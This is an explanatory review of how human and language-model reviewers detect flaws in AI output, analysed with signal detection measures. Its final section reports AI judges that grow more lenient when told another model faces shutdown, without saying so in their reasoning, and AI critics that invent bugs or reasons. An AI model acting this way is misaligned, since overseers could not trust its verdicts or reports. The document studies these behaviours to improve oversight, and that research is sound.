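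| Attitude to AI | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less favorable than the median | 32% | 37% | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| At the median or more favorable | 39% | 35% | 0.68 | +0.06 |

The skeptics were more willing to reject figures, but they also seem to have been slightly better at telling wrong figures from correct ones. They missed 32% of the wrong figures and rejected 37% of the correct ones. With the other group's d′, they would have had to reject 42% of the correct figures to reach the same miss rate. The evidence for a difference in criterion (c) is stronger than the evidence for a difference in d′. If we treat the estimates for misses and false alarms as independent, a rough 95% interval is 0.08 to 0.19 for the difference in c, and barely above zero to about 0.24 for the difference in d′.

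The false-alarm rates also depend heavily on a single table. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure from a BlackBerry report, because recognizing it as correct required knowing that companies can calculate emissions from their electricity in two ways. That table was evidently one of the three with a correct figure, so it alone accounts for about 26 percentage points of the overall false-alarm rate. The gap in false alarms between skeptics and enthusiasts might well have been different with three other tables.

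### Why distrust may not be the cause

The skeptics may simply have been better at reading tables, since nobody assigned these attitudes at random. Beck and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no group that worked without AI suggestions. Their model adjusts for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, but not for education or skill with numbers. The adjustment for time suggests that the skeptics didn't do better merely by working longer.

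The results for people without attitude scores are another reason for caution. For the same type of reviewer, the model predicts that they would miss 37% of errors and reject 37% of correct figures, a d′ of about 0.66. If their attitudes were similar to those of the people surveyed, their d′ should be between 0.68 and 0.80. People who answer a survey and come back a week later for another task may be more careful than average. This wouldn't explain the difference between the two attitude groups, since both came back, but it does mean that the result may not hold for reviewers in general.

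In the published version (*Harvard Data Science Review*, 2026), Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The dissertation's figures don't clearly support this. There, the difference in accuracy associated with attitude is less than half as large as the difference between the fastest quarter of participants and everyone else, and smaller than the largest difference between ethnic groups. The published analysis divides attitudes into quarters instead of halves, which may show a larger gap between the extremes. Even so, a 7-point difference in misses is modest.

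Little other evidence links distrust to error detection. Mistrust was unrelated to accuracy in Parrish and colleagues' reading-comprehension experiment, and the Greek teachers' doubts about AI grading didn't make them quicker to correct its harsh marks.

A better test would attribute the same figures to an AI for some reviewers and to a human assistant for others. If skeptics outperformed enthusiasts only when they thought an AI had produced the figures, distrust of AI would be the likely reason. If they did better in both cases, they would probably just be better at the task.

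### When skeptics would be less accurate

Skeptics were more accurate partly because so many of the figures were wrong. Four of the seven figures (57%) contained errors, and at that error rate, the hit and false-alarm rates in the table give the skeptics 66% accuracy and the others 63%. If only 10% of the figures had been wrong and those rates had stayed the same, the skeptics would have scored 63% and the others 65%. The two groups would be equally accurate at an error rate of about 27%.

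In 1,000 figures with 100 errors, the skeptics would catch about 7 more errors and wrongly reject about 24 more correct figures. They would be the better choice only if a miss were more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. These numbers are rough, because the gap in false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from a fraction of a percentage point to 5 points. Reviewers might also reject figures more or less readily if errors were rarer. But a company that hired skeptics because they were more accurate in this experiment could get less accurate reviews if its AI made few mistakes.

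### Making it harder to object

The researchers also randomly varied three parts of the task, so these results are better evidence about causes. The clearest effect came from requiring half the participants to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. These participants rejected fewer figures of both kinds.

Accuracy didn't fall under this requirement. People accepted more wrong figures, and the paper's abstract emphasizes this increase, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. In a simple comparison, accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it (p = 0.028), while the regression analysis found no significant difference. Averaged over the other conditions, the dissertation's estimates imply that the requirement raised misses by about 5 percentage points and cut false alarms by about 7. With four wrong figures and three right ones, these changes almost cancel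 out in overall accuracy. The requirement therefore seems to have raised the criterion for rejecting a figure without changing sensitivity much.

Beck and colleagues think that people accepted doubtful figures to avoid the extra work. The requirement to supply corrections may also have made people check their suspicions, since someone who thinks a figure is wrong has to find the right one in the table and may discover that the AI was correct. Participants took longer under this requirement, which fits both explanations. To separate them, researchers could have everyone type the value they believe is correct, whether they accept or reject the AI's figure, so that both take the same effort.

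The same imbalance exists in any review system where approving takes one click and objecting takes a written explanation. If 100 of 1,000 figures were wrong, the same changes would add about 5 misses and remove about 66 false alarms. That would be a good trade for most routine data but could be a terrible one for drug doses. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group only judge the figures and another correct those the first group flags. The judges would then have no reason to avoid objecting, and the second group could also catch some of the judges' false alarms.

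### First impressions and a bonus

Beck and colleagues also expected early experience with the AI to affect how people judged the rest of its figures. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, but this made no clear difference to how they judged the remaining seven. Participants may have had firm beliefs about AI that three examples couldn't shift, or they may have judged each table afresh. Some may also have missed the early errors. Participants apparently received no feedback, so anyone who accepted the three wrong figures would have had no reason to think worse of the AI.

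Beck and colleagues cite research by Nourani and colleagues in which the order did matter. People relied more on a system and made more errors when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Three tables in a ten-table task may have been too little experience to produce this effect.

The researchers also offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but this had no clear effect either. The bonus was worth only 7.5 pence per person on average, on top of a payment of £1.95, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of larger rewards. Some participants also sent messages saying that they found the task motivating in itself, and people who are already trying hard may have little room to improve.

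### Errors that careful readers still missed

Reviewers' success depended much more on the kind of error than on their attitude to AI. They caught 82% of errors in which the AI had garbled a number, for example by confusing two digits, and about 77% of those in which it had copied a number from the wrong year or emissions category. But they caught only 31% of errors that could be recognized only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

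The rules appeared in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen. They required, for instance, that a figure cover the whole company and be an absolute amount, not a percentage. Reviewers can check a digit against the table without understanding what it measures, but they have to understand both the rule and the table to see that a correctly copied number is the wrong one to use. Most people didn't gain that understanding from having the rules on screen. Similarly, a checklist didn't help code reviewers who believed MD5 was secure.

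Beck and colleagues don't break these results down by attitude. If the skeptics' advantage came from reading more carefully, it should be larger for wrong digits and misplaced numbers than for errors that depended on the rules. If it were equally large for all these errors, general ability or a greater readiness to reject would be a more likely explanation.

The fastest quarter of reviewers missed more errors than the rest, but accuracy was about the same across the other three quarters. Slower reviewers also rejected more correct figures. Getting people to stop rushing may therefore be worthwhile, but asking careful reviewers to take longer probably isn't.

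### Choosing reviewers by attitude

Beck and colleagues recommend measuring reviewers' attitudes toward AI in advance and choosing a diverse group where possible. They worry that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may overlook errors when they evaluate AI systems. This is plausible, but AI researchers also know more about how these systems fail. An experiment with online workers reading emissions tables can't show which matters more.

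Attitude also poorly predicts how many errors any one person will miss. Individual miss rates typically differed from the model's predictions by about 26 percentage points, while the two attitude groups differed by 7. Much of that individual variation is luck, since each person's rate is based on only four errors, but hiring only skeptics would still bring in many poor reviewers and turn away many good ones.

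Testing how well people do the job makes more sense. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course on collecting training data, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) recommend that annotators pass a test on a "gold set" of items with known answers before they start. The set needs to be fairly long and include plenty of sound items as well as flawed ones. Even with 50 of each, a person's hit rate and false-alarm rate would each have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

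Feedback can also improve judgment directly. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts and asked which one a person had written. Participants who were told after each pair whether they were right became more accurate, and their confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. Because each pair contained one human text and one AI text, they couldn't improve simply by suspecting AI more often. Recognizing AI writing is a different skill from finding errors in it, but reviewers who practice on planted errors might improve in the same way.

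If an organization knows its reviewers' attitudes, it could give each output to one skeptic and one enthusiast and send disagreements to a third person. Beck's dissertation suggests a similar procedure but doesn't pair reviewers by attitude. Frequent disagreement would show that the verdict depends on the reviewer.

A mix of attitudes among reviewers matters more when a task has no agreed right answer, such as labeling the tone of a message. After an experiment with 410 annotators, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) warn in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* that having people review an AI's labels in such tasks can change the overall distribution of labels. This can distort any later test of an AI against those labels. A gold set can't identify the best reviewers for these tasks, because no agreed standard shows either skeptics or enthusiasts to be wrong. If all the reviewers like AI, the finished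 labels may reflect the AI's output more than the opinions of the people they are meant to represent.

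## Reviewers' expectations of how often the AI is wrong

A person's general attitude to AI doesn't reliably predict how often they expect a particular system to fail. An enthusiast may know from experience that a transcription tool garbles one name in five, and a skeptic may have read that a diagnostic model is 96% accurate. These expectations matter because people often miss things that they rarely come across.

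### Why people miss rare targets

People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (*Nature*, 2005). Participants looked at cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage and reported whether each contained a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

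Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, radiologists missed 30% of a set of cancers during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a group of cases where cancer was common.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe a leading explanation of the effect. When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they call something a target, and they stop searching sooner. Haste alone can't explain the effect, because when Wolfe and Van Wert put targets in 98% of images, false alarms rose even though the very frequent "yes" answers were no faster (abstract quoted in Schneier, *The Limits of Visual Inspection*).

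Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations higher at low prevalence, while sensitivity did not change significantly. The size of the shift is uncertain because shifts were larger in smaller studies, which may reflect publication bias, and because more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

The shift was also larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, they mostly learn that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, the effect is often weaker, and in some sorting tasks it reverses, so that people count more things as targets as clear examples become scarce. This makes the baggage results harder to apply to AI, where the amount of feedback varies. A programmer who runs each piece of code gets quick feedback, but someone who approves AI summaries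 may never learn which ones were wrong.

The rarity of each kind of flaw also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) studied a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Similarly, a reviewer who often finds small mistakes in an AI's work could stay generally alert but still miss an invented court case if the AI hardly ever invents one.

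### Practice with frequent targets

The prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only one improved the detection of rare targets. The researchers broke up long stretches of low-prevalence searching, done without feedback, with short bursts in which targets were common and participants received feedback. The bursts lowered people's criterion for reporting a target, and it stayed lower when they returned to low-prevalence searching. They caught more targets but also raised more false alarms, so the bursts did not clearly improve their ability to tell whether a target was present.

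Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested a similar idea on a commercial platform where people label medical images for prize money. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. One third of the images had known answers and came with feedback; the rest came without feedback. Cancerous cells made up either 20% or 50% of the feedback images, depending on the group, and 20% of the other images in every group.

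Participants whose feedback images were 20% cancerous missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the healthy ones. With balanced feedback, misses fell and false alarms rose, bringing the two rates much closer. The 20% group's rates imply a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about +0.4. If both kinds of error were equally bad, the best c at that prevalence would be about +0.9, so these participants were already more suspicious than they needed to be. Balanced feedback still makes sense here because missing a cancer is usually much worse than a false alarm.

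Adding more reviewers doesn't reliably solve the problem, because they all see the same low rate of flaws and tend to err in the same direction. Epping and colleagues also reanalyzed data from students who knew that only 10% of the cells in a block were cancerous. Individuals missed 51% of these cells, and a majority vote of seven missed even more. When each person is more likely than not to miss a flaw, a majority vote makes a miss more likely. If seven reviewers each had an independent 60% chance of missing a flaw, the majority would miss it 71% of the time.

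The bias also passed into AI models. In the 20% group, yes-or-no votes missed 28% of cancerous cells, and image classifiers trained on those votes missed 24%. Epping and colleagues got much better labels by asking people for probabilities, correcting these using the images with known answers, and averaging them. These labels missed about 9% of cancerous cells, with about 3% false alarms. Asking for probabilities helps because a yes-or-no vote doesn't record the doubt of someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of cancer.

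A company that plants errors in rating work can change how often reviewers expect errors in the same way, but the planted errors need to resemble the ones that matter. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that adding known targets throughout a search, with feedback, reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often each particular target appeared among them. Practice on wrong dates may therefore do little to help reviewers detect invented quotations. Planted cases may also be no better than an extra reader. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding them to simulated breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

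### Telling reviewers how accurate the AI is

A published accuracy figure can set an expectation more directly. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 94 participants whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Most pairs came with an AI's verdict. The researchers described the AI as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy, but it was the same system throughout and was right about 93% of the time.

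Here, a flawed output is a wrong AI verdict, and a participant rejects it by giving the opposite answer. The paper's regression implies the following rates for a typical person and pair of faces:

| Stated accuracy | Wrong verdicts rejected (hits) | Right verdicts rejected (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73% | 5% |
| 70% | 79% | 6% |
| Unknown | 80% | 5% |

People told that the AI was 70% accurate seem to have rejected slightly more of its verdicts, both wrong and right, than people told it was 95% accurate. In 1,000 verdicts with 70 errors, they would catch about 5 more errors and wrongly reject about 9 more correct verdicts. That looks like a small shift in criterion, but the evidence is weak because only 14 of the 192 verdicts were wrong and no direct comparison between stated accuracies was significant.

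In a second experiment, Kokje and colleagues kept the number of AI errors constant and changed how often the two photographs in a pair showed different people. Nobody told the 78 participants about the change or gave them feedback. When mismatched pairs fell from 50% to 10% or 5% of the total, overall accuracy did not change significantly, but participants became biased toward answering "same person". At a border, this bias would mean fewer travelers wrongly stopped and more impostors let through.

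An exaggerated accuracy figure can do more damage if the system is failing. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

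Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because the AI was always wrong in the last block, 58% was also their hit rate, and someone who rejected every verdict would have scored 100%. Among those who classified each recording before seeing the AI's verdict, unassisted accuracy did not decline, so the recordings hadn't simply become harder. (In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the wrong visual display, as a further sign of malfunction.)

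Few participants realized that the 96% figure no longer applied. Only 12.5% reported a decline in reliability unprompted, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03, and among those who judged first, confidence in their own unaided answers fell sooner than trust in the AI. They apparently took disagreement with the AI as a sign that they were wrong. This is reasonable for someone who believes the AI is 96% accurate, so a false figure can be hard to discover from the cases alone.

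Even reviewers who notice errors may be slow to revise their expectations. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, three initial errors had no clear effect. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* cites evidence that expectations from experience and from instructions affect searches differently, so learning the true error rate may not undo the effect of a false figure. None of these AI experiments revealed the true rate and then had people continue reviewing. Reviewers who learned that a company had misled them might well ignore its later figures, even accurate ones.

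Exaggerating the AI's error rate to keep reviewers alert could lead them to flag too many correct outputs. Caruso and colleagues describe a simulated mammography experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which feedback that exaggerated misses reversed the usual prevalence effect, but participants became too ready to report cancer. The true error rate for the kind of task under review would give reviewers a better basis for deciding how readily to flag an output, and the company could update that rate as the system changed.

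### Seeing the AI's verdict first

Reviewers also form an expectation from the AI's verdict on a particular case, even without an accuracy figure. Suppose a system is right 96% of the time and calls a heart sound normal. Before listening, a physician should consider that verdict 24 times as likely to be right as wrong, so overruling it should take strong evidence. If the system's true accuracy has fallen to 60%, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, and much weaker evidence should be enough.

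In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), radiologists read 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer and 14 in which it had raised a false alarm. On the cancers that the AI missed, radiologists working without it had 32% higher sensitivity than those who used it. In medicine, "sensitivity" means the hit rate, not d′, so the radiologists who used the AI may have had a higher criterion for reporting cancer, looked less carefully, or both.

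Benk and Miller found that people's criterion shifted when they saw an AI's recommendation about the theme of a word set, but their accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly. The criterion also fell between the training and test phases in two of the three groups that saw recommendations, while it stayed stable in the unaided group. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. However, participants began very reluctant to say that a theme was present (c was about +1.2), so the recommendations may have moved them closer to the best criterion, depending on how many word sets contained a theme. The group averages also can't show whether people needed less evidence only when the AI said that the theme was there.

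Hiding the AI's verdict until the physicians had made their own judgment did not help them. When the AI was always wrong, those who judged first ended up with 52% accuracy, compared with 65% for those who saw the verdict immediately. Any answer the judge-first group changed to match the AI in that block went from right to wrong, so judging first helps only if people are willing to keep their answer when the AI disagrees.

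People can also defer too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid online participants to classify statements as true or false, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, so about 95% of the statements rated 95% likely to be true were true. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this had little effect on the quality of their own evidence. They lost more accuracy by overruling the AI, and when it was confident, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

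Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to people's overconfidence in their own evidence, not to distrust of the AI. If they are right, telling reviewers that the AI is accurate won't help much unless reviewers also learn how often their own objections are wrong. The contrast with the physicians makes sense because the AI's confidence was a good guide in the fact-checking task, while the advertised 96% accuracy was misleading for heart sounds. Training every reviewer to defer less would therefore be a mistake.

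### When it makes sense to check less

A reviewer can respond sensibly to a low error rate and still miss most of the remaining errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who wants to minimize total time, including the time that someone later spends dealing with missed flaws. If an output contains a flaw, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find the flaw. The best checking time is

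V = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (L − R)

Here q is the AI's error rate, L is the time lost to a missed flaw, and R is the time needed to repair one found during review. If q is below the threshold q†, checking takes more time than it saves.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, L is 600 and R is 10, so the threshold is about 0.85%. The formulas then give these results:

| AI's error rate | Best checking time per output | Flaws caught | Flaws missed per 1,000 outputs |
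|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

As the AI improves, the share of flaws the reviewer catches falls from 92% to zero, but the number missed never rises. A manager who saw only that share would wrongly conclude that the reviewer had become careless.

This conclusion depends on every flaw being equally harmful. A better AI may stop making minor mistakes first, so the remaining ones could be worse on average. If each missed flaw did as much harm as losing 6,000 minutes, a reviewer facing an error rate of 0.5% should spend about 9 minutes on each output and would catch 83% of the flaws. Reviewers therefore need to know both how common and how serious the remaining errors are.

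Reviewers also need to know how often the AI is wrong. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time but the reviewer believes it is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer would check for less than a minute and miss about 85 flaws per 1,000 outputs, instead of the 8.5 they would miss if they knew the true rate. Lijo calculates that this mistake wastes 33.5 minutes per output on average, while overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only about 7. This favors overestimating, but the model leaves out false alarms, which would increase the time wasted by overestimating.

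Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the reviewer was told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

A low catch rate can also result from a sensible criterion. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught only 44% of planted errors, with 10% false alarms, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about +0.7. About a quarter of the rated items contained planted errors, so the best c would have been about +1.0 if misses and false alarms were equally bad. Although the experts missed more than half of the errors, they would have made fewer mistakes in total by objecting slightly less often.

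False alarms help distinguish a higher criterion from a loss of sensitivity. Suppose a reviewer starts with 77% hits and 23% false alarms, and hits drop to 50% after the AI improves. If false alarms have dropped to 6.7%, only the criterion has changed. If they are still 23%, d′ has fallen from 1.5 to about 0.7.

Reduced effort can also lower false alarms, however. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which people looked at fewer objects when targets were rare, and an unexamined object can't cause a false alarm. If the reviewer in the example accepted half of the outputs unread and judged the rest as before, hits would fall to about 38% and false alarms to about 12%. Sensitivity would drop to 0.9 and c would rise from 0 to about 0.75, so researchers could easily mistake skipped work for caution. They can tell the two apart by recording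 how long people spend on each output and which sources they open.

These problems will grow as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues recommend letting the AI decide cases when it is confident and sending the rest to people. They estimate that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, would greatly reduce the share of statements sent to people and leave the combined system only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. People who see only uncertain cases at least have good reason to expect errors. But nobody would review the AI's confident mistakes, and average accuracy weights serious and trivial mistakes equally.

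Random checks of confident cases could catch some of these mistakes and show whether the error rate is as low as people believe. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 consecutive drafts without a flaw to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. That assumes the checkers find every flaw. If they miss half, as the students looking for rare cancerous cells did, they would need about 700 drafts that appear flawless.

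## Language models as reviewers, and how instructions change their verdicts

Language models now do much of the reviewing that people once did, such as grading answers, checking code for security flaws and screening outputs for safety. They are easier to experiment on than people, because a researcher can give a model the same output twice, with no record of the first verdict, and change only one sentence of the instructions. In most such experiments, that sentence changed how readily the model rejected work but had little effect on how well it told flawed work from sound work.

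### Critics that invent bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques of ChatGPT's code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and then rated critiques of it. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique.

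But the models' critiques also contained many more invented bugs and trivial complaints, and the models that invented more bugs caught more real ones. A critic that lists ten problems is more likely to include the right one than a critic that lists two. McAleese and colleagues could favor longer critiques to catch more real bugs or shorter ones to reduce invented bugs, but they didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

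Some changes improved the trade-off itself. CriticGPT caught more real bugs and made fewer false complaints than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited critiques caught about as many bugs as the model alone and contained fewer invented ones.

Later work shows that the wording of a request can shift the same balance. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a correct and a buggy version of more than 700 programs and asked whether each version met its written requirements. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. The longest also asked for an explanation and a corrected version of any program the model rejected. On one set of 164 tasks, GPT-4o rejected 43 correct programs with the short prompt and 120 with the longest, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 4 to 0.

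GPT-4o's perfect hit rate makes its d′ hard to estimate, but the other models' error rates point to a change in criterion (c). Gemini 2.0 Flash had a d′ of about 2.0 with both prompts, while its c fell from −0.36 to −0.59. For Claude, Mistral and Llama models, c fell by 0.24 to 0.70, and d′ rose or fell by less than 0.3.

The models often made up reasons for rejecting correct programs. In 48% of 4,190 such explanations, the main complaint was that the logic was wrong, often with no example to show it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. Asking for a fix may suggest to the model that the program is wrong. However, the longer prompt also changes the format of the answer, and asking Mistral for an explanation without a fix made it more lenient.

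Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, asked models to check solutions to math problems, keeping the request and answer format fixed. In some trials, the model had first reviewed and repaired a different solution. Compared with an unrelated exchange of similar length, the earlier repair raised the criterion and lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings. No change in d′ was statistically significant, but the test for d′ was only half as sensitive, and most estimates showed a slight improvement.

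The extra leniency was useful here because the models rejected far too many correct solutions. Ministral, a small model from Mistral, rejected 69% of correct solutions without the earlier exchange and 63% with it, while the share of flawed solutions it caught fell only from 97% to 96%. One of the researchers checked 50 of its original false alarms by hand and found that 41 were wrong and 8 reflected a stricter but defensible reading. The same shift could be harmful in a model that already missed many errors.

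Mazaheri and Mazaheri chose these three models because each had responded to at least one change of wording in a screening test. Two Gemma models responded to neither strict nor lenient instructions, and one of them raised slightly more false alarms after the earlier repair.

### A sentence about the stakes

For *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge whether code was safe or vulnerable. The main test set contained 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 benign counterparts. The researchers compared a neutral request with four others:

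| What the request emphasized | Average change in hit rate from neutral |
|---|---|
| Recognizing safe code keeps development moving and avoids delays | −25.4 points |
| Missing vulnerable code can cause a serious security breach | −0.2 points |
| Verify that the code follows security guidelines | −3.5 points |
| Identify potential violations of security guidelines | +16.1 points |

The warning about a breach may have added little because, as Shahriar and colleagues suggest, models already associate vulnerability checks with that danger. The benefit of keeping development moving is a less common consideration in a security review, and mentioning it gave the models a reason to approve code.

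Across 48 comparisons of reassuring and alarming wordings, including statements about the code's author and about earlier scans, each extra percentage point in the hit rate went with about one extra point in the false-alarm rate. Shahriar and colleagues compare the wording to a volume knob that controls how readily the model flags code.

However, the models could barely do this task. About half of the code they flagged was vulnerable, the same proportion as in the whole test set. Their d′ must therefore have been close to zero, and at d′ = 0 any change in the criterion raises or lowers hits and false alarms together. The experiment shows that changing the wording didn't give these models an ability they lacked. It is weaker evidence about how wording would affect a reviewer that could already tell vulnerable code from safe code.

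GPT-5.2 sometimes flagged vulnerable code for the wrong reason. It flagged nine vulnerable pieces of code only after the researchers attributed them to a senior security engineer. It named the real flaw in two cases and was partly right in two more, but in the other five it reported a flaw that was clearly not the real one.

Telling a judge what will happen to the model under review can also affect its verdict. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, told three judge models that low scores would lead to the other model's retraining, that low scores would lead to its shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. All three messages made the judges slightly more lenient, lowering the share of responses they called unsafe by about 3 percentage points on average, although the researchers had expected the release message to make them stricter.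 The largest drop on the main safety test was for subtly harmful responses, where one judge's detection rate fell from 33% to 23% after the release message.

A keyword search of that judge's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so a reader would have seen no sign of their influence. But the sentence changed few verdicts on average, so in most cases there was no influence to mention.

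A change in the verdict can be correct. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), replacing a strict rubric with a lenient one flipped between 32% and 70.5% of four models' verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. A rubric defines what counts as unsafe, so the right answer may change with it, whereas the prospect of another model's shutdown doesn't change whether its response was harmful.

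### Longer displays of working

Models often present an answer with an account of how they reached it. *Beyond Accuracy* tested whether such accounts affect five models acting as overseers. The overseers checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct recommendation and a flawed one that broke exactly one of the user's requirements, and the reviews shown always included one that exposed the flaw. The most elaborate account included a claim to have double-checked the requirement that the flawed recommendation broke.

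One might expect this to win the overseers' trust. In fact, they rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts became more detailed:

| Account shown | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with the extra claim | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

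The rise in false alarms is clear, but the evidence that d′ stayed the same is weaker. With the two most detailed accounts, the overseers caught all of roughly 285 flawed recommendations, so the calculated d′ depends on the correction for perfect scores. The true value could be as low as about 2.1 or much higher than 2.7. Overseers might also trust a detailed account more when the evidence against it is harder to find.

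The extra suspicion caused far more errors than it prevented. Compared with no account, a detailed one prevented misses on 1.4% of flawed recommendations but added false alarms on 21% of correct ones. If flawed and correct recommendations are equally common, the detailed account is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one recommendation in ten is flawed, a miss would have to be about 135 times as bad.

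The figures in the table come from trials in which the reviews didn't say which restaurant they described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review cut false alarms by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three most affected models when they saw the most elaborate account. About 60% of the reasons overseers had given for false alarms were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about, and adding the names eliminated this complaint. Even with the names, false alarms rose as the accounts became more detailed, and Qwen3-Next's rate went from 25% with no account to 65% with the most elaborate one. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the overseers treated a requirement as failed when no review confirmed that the restaurant met it.

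Without labels, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% with Qwen3-Next as the overseer, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% with two Claude Opus models. Qwen3-Next also reported about 94% confidence both when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and when it correctly accepted one, so a company couldn't use its confidence to filter out the false alarms.

### Telling a model how common something is

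Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, so the "signal" was AI authorship rather than a flaw. He tested six base models, trained only to predict text, and the assistants that developers had made by training them further. Some prompts said that 20% of the texts were AI-written, and others said 80%.

Raising the stated share made the models more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave almost every text the same answer whatever the stated share, so its measured criterion (c) couldn't change. Across all 72, c changed by an average of 1.19, while sensitivity (d′) changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction. Sensitivity was therefore roughly constant, although its change was statistically reliable in 28 comparisons.

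Raising the stated share of AI-written texts from 20% to 80% should increase the odds that a text is AI-written 16-fold, from 1:4 to 4:1. The base models' odds rose by factors of only about 1.2 to 4. Five of the six assistants overreacted, with factors of at least 39. For the smaller of two Gemma assistants, the factor was about 40,000, and it fell to about 270 when the sentence named the human share first. Part of this overreaction reflects the assistants' general tendency to give more extreme probabilities. Even so, giving a model reviewer the true error rate could make it far too suspicious or too trusting, so the effect is worth measuring on outputs with known answers.

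### How much of the criterion belongs to the model

Some models are strict or lenient however the request is worded. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 44 open models on decisions to act rather than on reviews, with questions such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could measure well, 18 said yes too rarely, and nearly all of those they retested remained reluctant under five rephrasings. Yet of two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one said yes too rarely and the other too often. The researchers could also shift the criterion by altering a model's internal activations, without a significant change in sensitivity.

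This is consistent with the framing experiments, because a neutral rephrasing gives a model no new reason to answer yes or no. A model's criterion in this test didn't consistently predict its criterion on other tests, so the result doesn't mean that each model has one fixed level of caution.

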